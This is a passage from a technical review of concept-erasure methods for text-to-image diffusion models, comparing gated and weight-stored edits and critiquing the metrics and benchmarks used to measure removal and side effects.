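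Training uses *MACE*'s attention loss, plus the ordinary denoising loss on the parts of the image outside the target. The protection of the supertype comes from the form of the LoRA. For group j, the edited matrix is

W + AⱼBⱼ

where the rows of Bⱼ are perpendicular to the main directions of the supertype's embeddings. Training changes only Aⱼ. If r is an embedding of "bird" within those directions, then Bⱼr = 0 and the output for r stays the same whatever Aⱼ becomes. *SPEED* protects retained concepts on the same principle. The guarantee applies to each LoRA separately. SuPLoRA then fuses the LoRAs with an objective like *MACE*'s, which fits the outputs only approximately, so the exact protection need not survive.

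Tu and colleagues tested it on 64 targets at once: 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for pornography. They used 100 other objects and 100 other celebrities to measure retention. The last column is the CLIP score for images of the supertypes.

| Method | Erased celebrities / objects recognised (%) | Nudity detections | Other celebrities / objects recognised (%) | Supertype CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
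| UCE | 9.87 / 7.81 | 163 | 73.62 / 47.87 | 24.81 |
| MACE | 6.25 / 9.17 | 158 | 78.50 / 50.63 | 25.51 |
| SuPLoRA | 7.50 / 4.17 | 121 | 83.38 / 65.00 | 26.09 |

SuPLoRA did better than *MACE* on everything except the erased celebrities, where it trailed by three images out of 240. Its clearest advantage is on other objects, although the paper reports its score there as 65.00% in one table and 61.50% in another. Objects from the unedited model were recognisable 97% of the time, so both figures are a large loss.

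Smaller tests show how the damage builds up.

| Concepts erased | MACE: other objects recognised (%) | SuPLoRA: other objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.87 | 93.38 |
| 10 objects and 10 celebrities | 81.25 | 87.00 |
| 20 objects | 79.87 | 82.50 |
| 20 objects and 20 celebrities | 59.12 | 73.88 |

With *MACE*, adding ten celebrities to the list of concepts to erase harmed other objects almost as much as adding ten more objects did. Choosing unrelated targets therefore doesn't avoid interference.

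The paper's ablations suggest that grouping mainly saves space. Putting the 64 targets into 16 groups reduces the total size of the LoRAs from 28.5 MB to 7.11 MB. Training a separate LoRA for each concept gave almost the same retention (72.50%, against 72.94% with grouping, averaged over objects and celebrities). Eight of the 14 object groups contain only one concept, so the savings come mostly from the celebrities and the birds.

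The choice of protected directions also contributed less than the theory implies. An ordinary LoRA had a supertype CLIP score of 25.19. Freezing B at random values raised it to 26.08, and choosing the perpendicular directions raised it only to 26.21. Tu and colleagues think freezing B at random values helps because it leaves training less freedom to disturb the model.

Shifting singular values can't provide the same exact protection. The output for r ("bird") stays unchanged only if δᵢ(vᵢᵀr) = 0 for every component, so a singular value can't shift if r has a non-zero projection onto the corresponding vᵢ. A combined spectral eraser could only weight the supertype heavily among its retained concepts, or use a gate to apply each eraser only to relevant prompts.

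## Switching an edit on only when the prompt calls for it

An edit stored in the weights acts on every prompt, including the many unrelated to the concept it erases. A gate limits this by setting how strongly the edit acts for each prompt. If the gate stays closed for an unrelated prompt, even a crude edit can't damage the resulting image.

### A gated singular-value edit

Let g be a number between 0 and 1 that a gate computes from the prompt. A gated version of the spectral shifts δ is then

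W_g = U diag(σ + gδ) Vᵀ

which gives the original matrix at g = 0 and the full edit at g = 1. This formula is a construction. It combines Han and colleagues' spectral shifts with the gates of other erasers, so the experiments in this section are evidence about gates in general rather than about this particular edit. The gate takes the place of the fixed factor by which Han and colleagues rescaled their trained shifts.

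In the two-by-two example with singular values 10 and 5, a shift of −6 on the first singular value changed the output for (2, 1) from (20, 5) to (8, 5). At g = 0.5 the output is (14, 5), and at g = 0.1 it is (18.8, 5). As g rises from 0 to 1, the output of a single matrix moves in a straight line from the original to the edited version, but the finished picture may not change as evenly. Spectral Nullification fits the same formula, with a shift of −σᵢ for each component in the signature and g = 1 − α.

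Switching the edit for each prompt adds little memory or computation. A server that handles eight prompts at once needs eight vectors of scales for each matrix but only one copy of U and V. For a matrix with 320 rows and 768 columns, multiplying by Vᵀ, then the scales, then U takes about 348,000 multiplications per token, compared with 246,000 for the ordinary matrix. But keys and values depend only on the text, so if g stays fixed during denoising, the server can compute them once per prompt and reuse them at every step. If g changes between steps, the server could store the original keys and values separately from the change and combine them at each step.

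Several erasers, each with its own gate gₖ, can share a matrix by setting its singular values to σ + Σₖ gₖδ⁽ᵏ⁾ and clipping any negative ones to zero. A prompt about Van Gogh would then leave the Monet eraser mostly inactive, which reduces interference between erasers. But the gates have to close properly, because small openings add up. If twenty erasers lower the same component equally and each gate is open at 0.1, together they lower it as much as two fully open erasers.

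A single g per prompt also doesn't protect the rest of the picture once the gate opens. If the prompt asks for a portrait of two people and the eraser targets one of them, the full edit applies to the other too. Some published gates therefore work on single tokens or image regions.

### Gates that read the whole prompt

An early gated eraser comes from Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*. Their concept-SemiPermeable Membrane (SPM) adds a rank-1 LoRA to the linear and convolution layers of the U-Net. For an input x, a layer then outputs

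Wx + g (aᵀx) b

where the trained vector a determines which inputs activate the eraser, and the trained vector b is what it adds.

SPM trains a and b with g = 1, using the ESD loss and an anchoring loss that penalises any change in the model's predictions for sampled text encodings. By default, SPM samples an encoding r with probability proportional to 1 − |cos(r, c)|, where c is the target's encoding, so the anchoring loss mostly protects concepts unlike the target. It needs no list of concepts to retain.

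The gate comes in when the model generates an image. It takes the larger of two similarities:

g = max( cos(prompt, target), share of the target's tokens that appear in the prompt )

The first similarity is between the CLIP embeddings of the whole prompt and the target's name. For example, an eraser might target "Van Gogh" when the prompt is for a village under a swirling night sky in Van Gogh's style. The first similarity is then only 0.46, because the prompt also covers the village and the sky. But both words of the name appear in the prompt, so the second similarity is 1 and the eraser acts at full strength.

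The token count can also open the gate for an unrelated prompt. If "Tom" and "Cruise" are one token each, an eraser for Tom Cruise runs at half strength or more on a prompt for a cruise ship. If a prompt describes Van Gogh without naming him, only the first similarity can open the gate. The eraser would then probably run at less than half strength, since a prompt that does name him scores 0.46.

Lyu and colleagues tested the anchoring loss and the gate separately while erasing Mickey Mouse. The table shows the CLIP score for Mickey, which was 71.94 before the edit, on a larger scale than usual. The other columns show the FID between images from the edited and original models, where a lower FID means fewer side effects.

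| Version | Mickey: CLIP score | Snoopy: FID | Spongebob: FID | Pikachu: FID | Dog: FID | Legislator: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.68 | 103.50 | 120.97 | 98.70 | 37.80 | 60.61 |
| Anchoring loss only | 53.67 | 50.33 | 57.35 | 42.69 | 16.52 | 27.29 |
| Gate only | 54.06 | 42.25 | 44.54 | 35.61 | 17.69 | 28.34 |
| Both | 63.04 | 31.28 | 36.02 | 25.62 | 7.40 | 10.67 |

Adding the gate to the anchoring loss lowered the FID by 37 to 40% for the three cartoon characters and by 55 to 61% for dogs and legislators. A gate based on similarity should produce this pattern, because it closes further for concepts that have less in common with the target.

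In the first column, however, the gate raised Mickey's CLIP score by more than 8 points, with or without the anchoring loss. It should have made no difference to the erasure, because any prompt that contains the word "Mickey" should open the gate fully. The paper attributes the higher scores to backgrounds and other parts of the picture, but that doesn't explain why a fully open gate would change anything. The versions may have differed in more than the gate, which also makes the gate's benefits in the other columns less certain.

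SPM also sometimes needs more strength than its gate provides. Lyu and colleagues recommend doubling g for artistic styles, and they also doubled it for nudity.

*MapRoute*, by Li, Baixi and colleagues, places small modules called mappers after the text encoder. Each mapper is a linear map that turns one target concept into a replacement. For each prompt, the system picks the K mappers whose target embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the prompt's embedding and applies them one after another. The denoising network receives the altered embedding and stays unchanged.

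This keeps the work per prompt constant however many mappers there are. But choosing the top K only ranks the targets, so without a minimum similarity, a prompt for a bowl of fruit would still pass through K mappers. It would be unharmed only if each mapper left unrelated embeddings unchanged. The order in which the mappers are applied can also affect the result, as it does with projections. Li and colleagues report much less damage to unrelated concepts than earlier methods cause, but attributing this to the routing would require a comparison with the same mappers applied to every prompt.

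### Gates that read each token

*Precise, Fast, and Low-Cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* introduces the Adaptive Value Decomposer (AdaVD), which sets a separate strength for each token in each cross-attention layer. It needs no training. Let v be the value vector of a token in the prompt and t the value vector that the same layer computes for the last word of the target's name. AdaVD replaces v with

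v′ = v − g (tᵀv / tᵀt) t, with g = s / (1 + exp(−p(cos(t, v) − ε)))

The fraction measures how far v extends along t, so when g = 1 the edit removes exactly the component of v along t. The start token is exempt. If there are several targets, each has its own gate.

For objects, styles and celebrities, AdaVD uses s = 2, p = 100 and ε = 0.93, which make the gate very steep: g is 0.09 at a cosine similarity of 0.90, exactly 1 at 0.93 and 1.91 at 0.96. So for a token that closely matches the target, AdaVD subtracts more than the shared part. If v equals t, the result is almost exactly −t, much as the ESD loss at η = 1 reverses the model's push towards a concept.

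The paper gives a similarity of 0.65 between Snoopy and Mickey, which makes g almost zero. Erasing Snoopy still changed the Mickey images slightly. Similarities differ between layers and tokens, so the gate probably opened for some of them.

Neither the values nor the gate depends on the denoising step, so a program could compute the edited values once per prompt. The tested version of AdaVD took 1.8 seconds to generate an image, compared with 0.9 seconds for models with the edit in their weights.

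To spare structure that the target shares with other concepts, Upman et al. keep AdaVD's gate but change the direction of the edit. Their method, Covariance-Aware Retained-subspace Erasure (CARE), replaces t with

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

The rows of B are the value vectors of M retained concepts, normally six. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that those concepts use heavily, and a smaller γ strengthens this effect.

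Suppose t = (1, 1), the only retained value is (1, 0), and γ = 0.5. The matrix in brackets is then diagonal, with entries 1.5 and 0.5, and d points along (1, 3). With the gate at 1, erasing along t would change the retained value to (0.5, −0.5), while erasing along d changes it to (0.9, −0.3), which is less than half as large a change. Erasing along d therefore protects the retained value better, but it erases the target less completely, leaving it at (0.6, −0.2) instead of zero.

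The table compares the three methods at erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unedited model's CLIP score for Snoopy was 28.51.

| Method | Snoopy: CLIP score | Mickey: FID | Spongebob: FID | Pikachu: FID | Dog: FID | Legislator: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 23.89 | 33.06 | 34.70 | 23.89 | 19.61 | 18.26 |
| AdaVD | 20.28 | 5.72 | 8.56 | 5.79 | 2.32 | 6.07 |
| CARE | 19.42 | 4.43 | 7.42 | 4.74 | 1.95 | 5.32 |

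AdaVD erased Snoopy more thoroughly than SPM and changed the other images much less. Lyu and colleagues' own results for SPM are better, with FIDs of 7.40 for "legislator" and 10.11 for "dog", but their FIDs for the cartoon characters are still far higher than AdaVD's. Upman et al. copied the scores for SPM and AdaVD from the AdaVD paper and ran only CARE themselves, so small differences between CARE and AdaVD may not be meaningful.

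The paper has no numerical test with the gate switched off, so these comparisons don't show how much of AdaVD's low FID comes from its gate. In the paper's images, lowering the threshold ε erased Snoopy more completely but also changed Mickey more, and the combination of s = 2 and ε = 0.6 erased too much.

CARE uses the same gate as AdaVD but a different direction. In a smaller test that ran both methods under the same conditions, erasing Bruce Lee gave Tom Cruise's images an FID of 11.72 with AdaVD and 6.53 with CARE. Changing the direction has no effect when the gate is closed, so AdaVD's gate must have opened on some tokens in the prompts for Tom Cruise.

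The same test shows that CARE needs careful tuning. Upman et al. describe γ as a continuous control, but Bruce Lee's CLIP score jumped from 17.19 at γ = 0.2 to 30.01 at γ = 0.1, almost the unedited model's score. Choosing retained concepts related to the target weakened the erasure and changed Tom Cruise's images more. CARE can also have trouble with several targets. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's score was 22.55, compared with 19.93 for AdaVD.

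### Gates that read the image

Lee, Lim and Chun, in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, consider pictures in which the target appears next to something the model should keep. Their method, GLoCE, adds a small module to the outputs of the network's layers, with a gate at every image position. If xₙ is the feature vector at position n, the module replaces it with

(1 − gₙ) xₙ + gₙ (P xₙ + b)

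The matrix P removes the target's main directions from the features and projects the rest onto the main directions of a replacement, such as "a celebrity". The vector b moves the target's average features to the replacement's average. For celebrities, P removes 16 directions and keeps two.

The gate measures how far the features extend along directions that distinguish the target from a general category:

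gₙ = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(‖Vᵀ(xₙ − x̄)‖² − τ)))

Here x̄ is the average feature vector for the category, the columns of V are the target's main directions after subtracting x̄, and κ is so large that the gate is nearly always fully open or fully closed. For celebrities, V has one column. GLoCE calculates everything from a few generated images, without gradient descent.

To set the threshold τ, the method generates images of retained concepts that resemble the target. It finds the highest score at any position in these images, averages this over the concepts, and adds the variance of the scores times a factor τ₁. A larger τ₁ makes the gate harder to open.

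Lee and colleagues erased 50 celebrities and then generated pictures that each showed one of them with a celebrity the model should keep. They used a face recogniser to identify both people.

| Setting | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Retained celebrities recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.67 | 74.83 |
| Gate, τ₁ = 0.5 | 1.67 | 80.17 |
| Gate, τ₁ = 1 | 1.67 | 85.83 |
| Gate, τ₁ = 2.5 | 1.17 | 95.17 |
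| Gate, τ₁ = 5 | 6.50 | 97.83 |

This is the clearest measurement of what a gate preserves. At τ₁ = 2.5, the gate kept an extra 20 percentage points of the retained celebrities recognisable, while erasure was half a point worse. MACE, which has no gate, left 9.50% of the erased celebrities and 81.83% of the retained ones recognisable. The measure covers only faces, so changes to clothing or background could have gone unnoticed.

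A gate on image positions suits a face better than a painter's style, because a style covers the whole picture. Lee and colleagues also erased 100 artistic styles while keeping the celebrities in the pictures, but the only evidence they give for this is example images. GLoCE also has to recompute its gates at every denoising step, because the image features change each time.

A gate of this kind could also control singular-value edits. A cross-attention layer's output depends linearly on its OV matrices, so the program could compute the original and edited outputs from the same attention weights and mix them at each position according to gₙ.

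### Missed targets and false alarms

A gate can wrongly stay closed when the target is present or wrongly open when it is absent. Moving the threshold usually reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Suppose an edit removes the target from 95% of images when fully active, and the gate opens on 90% of prompts for that target. The gated eraser then removes the target from only about 86% of images, and anyone can recover the concept by finding prompts that keep the gate closed. If the same gate opens on 2% of harmless prompts, the average side effects on harmless prompts fall by a factor of 50, but that 2%, which is likely to consist of prompts for the concepts most similar to the target, still gets the full side effects.

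Paraphrases are the main weakness of text-based gates. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with "mammal" erased that still draws a poodle when the prompt names a poodle but doesn't mention mammals. AdaVD had a similar problem with a prompt that described "The Starry Night" as a famous work in Van Gogh's style. The words "Starry Night" also evoke his style, but their tokens differ too much from "Gogh" for the edit to suppress them. Doubling s or adding "Starry Night" as a second target fixed this case.

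Dai and colleagues look up word relations in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. On a benchmark of indirect references to the target, their full method lowered the evasion score to 10.02, from 29.54 for an eraser that relies on text similarity. But because WordNet lists "bat" as a mammal, a prompt for a baseball bat could switch the edit on by mistake, so they added a rule that checks the whole compound before its last word. The method also has trouble with words broader than the target, since "flower" in a prompt may or may not mean the target "rose".

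Basing the gate on the image avoids the dependence on the prompt's wording. Across 4,703 prompts, most of which don't openly ask for nudity, GLoCE's images contained 8 exposed body parts, compared with 743 for the unedited model and 89 for RECE. GLoCE also reduced the Ring-A-Bell attack's success rate to zero. Lee and colleagues report these results for the whole method rather than the gate alone, but the gate can't have missed many cases. This agrees with Moon and colleagues' comparison of activations with text embeddings. The UnlearnDiff attack, which optimises its prompts against the edited model, still succeeded 39% of the time.

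Whether a change to a neighbouring concept counts as a false alarm depends partly on what the eraser is meant to remove. SPM's eraser for Mickey also altered Minnie, and Lyu and colleagues point out that people may disagree about whether it should, since the two share features such as round black ears. In a clearer mistake, the prompt named Mickey but the original model had drawn something else. The name opened the gate and the edit changed a picture that had nothing in it to erase, which a gate based on the image could have avoided.

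Even a gate that opens at the right time can still affect the rest of the prompt. Dai and colleagues describe a case where erasing "car" from "a blue car next to a dog" targeted the right object but transferred its blue colour to the dog.

### Removable modules and stored edits

A gate requires code that runs with the model. A fixed matrix can't replace it, because the matrix gives the same output for the same token embedding in every prompt. CLIP's start token, for example, always has the same embedding, but a gated singular-value edit gives it a value that depends on the rest of the prompt. A developer can store an edit in the weights only by fixing g in advance, which brings back the side effects on harmless prompts.

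A company that hosts its own model can add an eraser as a removable module when a complaint arrives, correct its threshold later, or withdraw it, all without changing the model's weights. One copy of the model can serve customers or countries with different rules. Users can't switch the gate off, though they can still look for prompts that it misses.

The added generation time depends on the kind of module. Lyu and colleagues report 3 seconds per image plus 0.15 seconds for each SPM, so twenty SPMs double the time. Gated spectral shifts would avoid most of this increase, since the shifts for all the erasers add up to one vector per matrix before the model processes the prompt.

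Modules can also work on more than one model. Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used them, without further training, on version 1.5 and on popular models fine-tuned by others. The erasures succeeded in their examples, except that the nudity eraser failed on one fine-tuned model until they doubled its strength. To transfer a spectral shift, one would have to compute the change U diag(δ) Vᵀ with the original model's singular vectors and add it to the fine-tuned model's weights. Adding δ to the fine-tuned model's own singular values could alter the wrong components, because fine-tuning changes the singular vectors and may change their order.

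If a developer releases the weights openly, anyone who wants to generate the concept can leave the module out. Lee and colleagues criticise filters and guidance methods for this weakness, but GLoCE shares it. The module may even help such a user, because it shows which components to suppress, and the user could amplify them instead.

An edit stored in the weights is harder to undo than a gated module, so it is better for an open release. But it achieves little if the original weights are already public, and prompts it didn't cover may still bring the concept back. A developer could use both methods, storing edits for content that no user should get and offering gated modules for everything else. People who run the model for others could then install the modules they need, such as one that blocks imitation of an artist who has objected to it.

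## Measuring removal, side effects and what remains

Published scores for the same eraser often disagree, as they did for MACE on the Ring-A-Bell prompts. Some of these gaps come from differences in how researchers run the method, and others come from the measures, each of which misses something that matters for erasure.

### Scores for the target concept

The simplest test is to prompt the edited model with the target's name and run a classifier on the images. The result means little without the unedited model's score. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) prompted unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with long descriptions of celebrities that left out their names. A classifier failed to find the right person in 92.5% of the images, so an erasure method that changed nothing would appear to succeed at that rate.

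Many papers also give a CLIP score for the target. *DuMo* (2025) defines it as the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt, which papers often multiply by 100. The score can stay high after the target has gone if the new image shows something similar. Of the seven erasers in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the target less likely, had the highest, and therefore worst, CLIP score at 24.3. But a classifier recognised the target in 0.6% of its images, compared with 1.0% for ESD-u, which had a CLIP score of 20.9.

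The usual test for nudity generates one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and counts the exposed body parts that NudeNet detects. The counts depend on which parts a paper includes. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports 1,234 detections for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, of which 330 are armpits. Das Biswas and colleagues counted 646 for the same model. An eraser could lower the larger count by about a quarter just by covering armpits.

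Detectors also make mistakes. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet often flags censored or non-explicit images, and instead uses a model that checks for recognisable explicit nudity. Ziv and Sharif ran two detectors on the same images from FLUX Dev after ESD training. NudeNet flagged 5.7% of them, while SD-Checker, a CLIP-based filter from early Stable Diffusion releases, flagged 32.5%. Compared with the unedited model, ESD removed 78% of the nudity according to NudeNet and 47% according to SD-Checker.

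The measured failure rate also depends on how many images are generated per prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with ESD, NudeNet flagged 8.2% of single images. When Ziv and Sharif generated five images per prompt, 26.5% of the prompts produced at least one flagged image. The second rate is more relevant when users can generate repeatedly from the same prompt. Ziv and Sharif also found the I2P prompts not explicit enough and took 1,000 prompts from a more explicit collection for their main tests.

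### What adversarial prompt sets test

Researchers design adversarial prompts to make an edited model generate the erased concept, often without naming it. These prompts test whether the edit does more than stop the model from generating the concept when a prompt names it. Some prompt sets are fixed, so every erasure method is tested on the same prompts. Other attacks search for prompts that work against a specific edited model, which makes them harder to withstand.

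The attack success rate counts the images that a detector flags, so it depends on the detector's threshold. If a detector assigns five images confidences of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1, the attack succeeds four times out of five at a threshold of 0.2, but only once at 0.6. Ziv and Sharif used NudeNet's default of 0.2, and the same models would appear safer at a higher threshold.

Small prompt sets make measured success rates noisy. The Ring-A-Bell set in Bae and colleagues' test has 95 prompts per version. With one image per prompt and a true success rate of 40%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two erasers is weak evidence that one is better.

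A low success rate shows that the tested attacks failed. It doesn't show that the model has lost the concept, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*. Ordinary and adversarial prompts both reach the model only through its text input, so other tests are needed to find out what the rest of the network can still generate.

### Why a low FID can mean that nothing was erased

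Researchers usually check general image quality on captions from COCO. To compute the FID, they pass two sets of images through a neural network and compare the means and covariances of the resulting features. For a single feature with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the distance is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The second set can be real photographs or images from the unedited model. FID compares whole sets, so shuffling the captions among the images would not change it.

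A model can have a good FID even if the concept has not been removed. If an eraser changed no weights, the model would produce the same images as before from the same prompts and starting noise, and the FID between the two sets would be zero, the best possible score. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) compared edited models' images with COCO photographs. The method FMN had an FID of 17.71, slightly better than the unedited model's 17.87, but it removed nudity from only 32% of the test images.

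The FID can also miss heavy damage. AdvUnlearn, which trains the eraser against adversarial prompts, had an FID of 18.48 in the same study, only 0.61 above the unedited model. But its text-matching score fell by 64.5% on harmless rewrites of the I2P prompts. In Wei and colleagues' test on objects, ESD improved the FID from 42.85 to 34.81 while making similar objects harder to generate.

FIDs from different papers are rarely comparable. The method in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* has an FID of 27.33 and 224 detections of exposed body parts at its weaker setting, and an FID of 29.64 and 180 detections at its stronger one. These two FIDs can be compared because they come from the same test, but comparing either with the 17.71 for FMN would be meaningless.

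The CLIP score on COCO captions checks whether each image matches its caption, but it is weaker at checking how the parts of the caption fit together. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) note in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that text encoders often treat a prompt as a bag of words. If a model given the prompt "a green banana and a brown dog" swaps the colours, the CLIP score may therefore hardly change. Ziv and Sharif prefer HPSv2, a score trained on human preferences that also takes the prompt into account.

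### EMMA: descriptions and similar concepts

Wei and colleagues' benchmark covers 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artistic styles, 30 logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. Its 13 metrics measure removal, retention, speed, image quality and social bias. For each target, the prompts include the concept's name, variations of that name, and short and long descriptions that omit it. Retention prompts cover randomly chosen concepts and the five that ChatGPT listed as most similar to the target. Wei and colleagues generated 30 images per prompt and used a separate classifier for each domain.

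The table shows the results for objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with removal scores converted to the share of images that still contain the target.

| Model | Target found when named (%) | Target found from long descriptions (%) | Random other objects found (%) | Similar objects found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.3 | 76.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| CA | 83.5 | 78.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 38.3 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
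| UCE | 17.4 | 26.2 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 29.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |

MACE looks nearly perfect when the prompt names the erased object, but the object reappears in almost a third of images when the prompt is a long description. UCE does worse than MACE on names and slightly better on descriptions, so their ranking depends on the prompts used. Testing randomly chosen retained concepts misses most of the damage. With MACE, scores for these concepts fell by less than 3 percentage points, while scores for objects similar to the erased one fell by 15. For example, models that had lost "bicycle" had trouble with motorbikes.

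Recognition of similar styles fell further, from 68.7% to 20.0% with ESD and to 58.1% with MACE. FMN, which Wei and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1, erased no objects.

To test for bias, Wei and colleagues measured whether images for neutral prompts such as "a person" look more like those for men than those for women, and made similar comparisons for ethnicity. They conclude that ESD consistently amplifies both kinds of bias, but their CLIP-based scores support this only for gender, where the bias rose in all five domains. For ethnicity, the scores fell or did not change.

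### Damage to composition

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested whether removing nudity affects unrelated prompts. They ran 16 erasers for Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of them in two versions, on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts that combine objects, colours, positions and numbers. They also ran 12 of the erasers on GenEval, a similar benchmark. To measure removal, they used 200 I2P prompts, all of which produced nudity in the unedited model. They then had a language model rewrite these prompts without the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man", and checked how well the images matched the new text.

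| Method | Nudity removed (%) | Composition score | Match with harmless rewrites | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.0 | 0.321 | 0.273 | 17.87 |
| FMN | 32.0 | 0.310 | 0.255 | 17.71 |
| SPM | 59.0 | 0.322 | 0.265 | 18.04 |
| UCE | 93.5 | 0.324 | 0.268 | 18.24 |
| RECE | 97.5 | 0.304 | 0.240 | 17.78 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.321 | 0.233 | 18.34 |
| SAFREE | 93.0 | 0.296 | 0.240 | 18.19 |
| ESD | 93.0 | 0.287 | 0.248 | 17.96 |
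| MACE | 89.5 | 0.267 | 0.173 | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100.0 | 0.203 | 0.097 | 18.48 |
| EraseDiff | 100.0 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 73.11 |

Scores for positions in the picture fell most, with a median loss of 31%. The average loss was 41%, but a few methods that nearly destroyed the model raised that figure. Colours had a median loss of 15%. On GenEval, UCE barely changed the success rate on prompts for a single object, which was 92.5% before the edit and 92.8% after. But success on prompts for two objects fell from 35.1% to 26.8%, a loss that a test with one object per prompt would have missed.

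Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that effective removal consistently degrades composition, but their table contains exceptions. ACE removed nudity from 99.5% of the images with no loss in its average composition score, and UCE's average rose slightly. Both methods scored lower on positions, so the averages hide some damage. Still, the results show that degraded composition is a common risk of removal but not an inevitable one.

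The results also conflict with other work. Bae and colleagues found that MACE had no effect on nudity from I2P prompts, whereas Komaei Koma and colleagues found that it removed 89.5%. The latter chose prompts on which the unedited model always failed, but that alone can't explain the gap. The two groups probably ran different versions or settings of MACE.

### Entanglement as a limit

Wang and colleagues argue that some damage is unavoidable because related concepts overlap inside the model. They record the average output of one cross-attention layer at one denoising step for many prompts. The outputs for prompts that produce a horse form a region in the space of activations, and so do those for a donkey. The entanglement coefficient is

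κ = volume of the target's region shared with other concepts / volume of the target's region

with every region slightly widened. It is 0 for a concept with no overlap and 1 for one that lies entirely inside the others.

Let ε be the highest probability with which any prompt can still produce the target, and γ the average distance by which the edit moves the activations of other concepts. Wang and colleagues assume that moving an activation by a distance x changes the probability of drawing a concept by at most Lx. To reduce the target's probability from near 1 to ε, the edit must then move the target's activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a share κ of the region also belongs to other concepts, their activations move too, which gives

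γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

With L = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the average movement must be at least 72 for a concept with κ = 0.8 and at least 18 for one with κ = 0.2.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The theorem requires the edit to move every activation in the target's region, so if the target is horses, it must also move a donkey's activation that falls there. A gate that depends on the prompt could leave the donkey's activation unchanged even if it resembled a horse's at that layer. The last step also equates a share of the target's region with a share of the prompts for other concepts. If donkeys were one concept in a thousand, a large overlap with horses would barely affect the average over all prompts. Wang and colleagues add a regularity assumption to justify this step.

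The experiments are informative even without the theorem. They covered 13 erasers and five targets (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle), with about 200 images for each target and type of prompt. Indirect prompts described a typical setting, such as a jockey at a racetrack, without naming the target. The last column of the table gives success on related concepts relative to the unedited model. STEREO trains against adversarial prompts, and SEOT changes the text embeddings during generation.

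| Method | Target absent when named (%) | Target found from indirect prompts (%) | Related concepts preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |

No method removed more than 90% of the targets while preserving more than 80% of the related concepts. TRUST, which fine-tunes only selected neurons, came closest, removing 94.2% of the targets and preserving 76.4% of the related concepts.

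Related concepts seem to move more when their overlap with the target is greater. For STEREO, their average movement rose from 75.9 for castle, with an estimated κ of 0.27, to 257.0 for dog, with an estimated κ of 0.89, so both quantities grew by a factor of about 3.3. But STEREO preserved only 32% of the concepts related to castle, so low overlap didn't prevent severe damage. When Wang and colleagues added five targets with κ between 0.37 and 0.83, average preservation across four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%. The choice of method made a much larger difference than the choice of target.

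All these targets are objects. It is unknown whether the same pattern holds for styles, people or nudity, the concepts developers most often want to erase.

### Steering away or destroying the concept

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* describes two ways an eraser can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt guides generation, so the model avoids the concept but could still produce it. In destruction-based removal, the model itself becomes unlikely to produce the concept. The prompt still guides generation toward the concept, but the model produces something similar instead.

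The researchers tested seven erasers on ten objects and three styles. One eraser, the task vector method, trains the model to produce more of the target concept and then moves its weights in the opposite direction. The first test searches for a text embedding that brings the concept back. In the second, the unedited model performs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model does the rest. The third adds extra noise during generation. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target.

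| Eraser | Ordinary prompt (%) | Embedding search (%) | Completing a picture (%) | Extra noise (%) | Unrelated concepts recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
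| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to remove the target when tested with an ordinary prompt, but the other tests show clear differences. Models edited with UCE, ESD-x and RECE, which change only cross-attention, kept most of their ability to draw the target. Gradient ascent left little of that ability, but it also damaged unrelated concepts far more. A model that can hardly draw anything would pass all of these tests, so a good control would also test whether each edited model can complete pictures of unrelated concepts.

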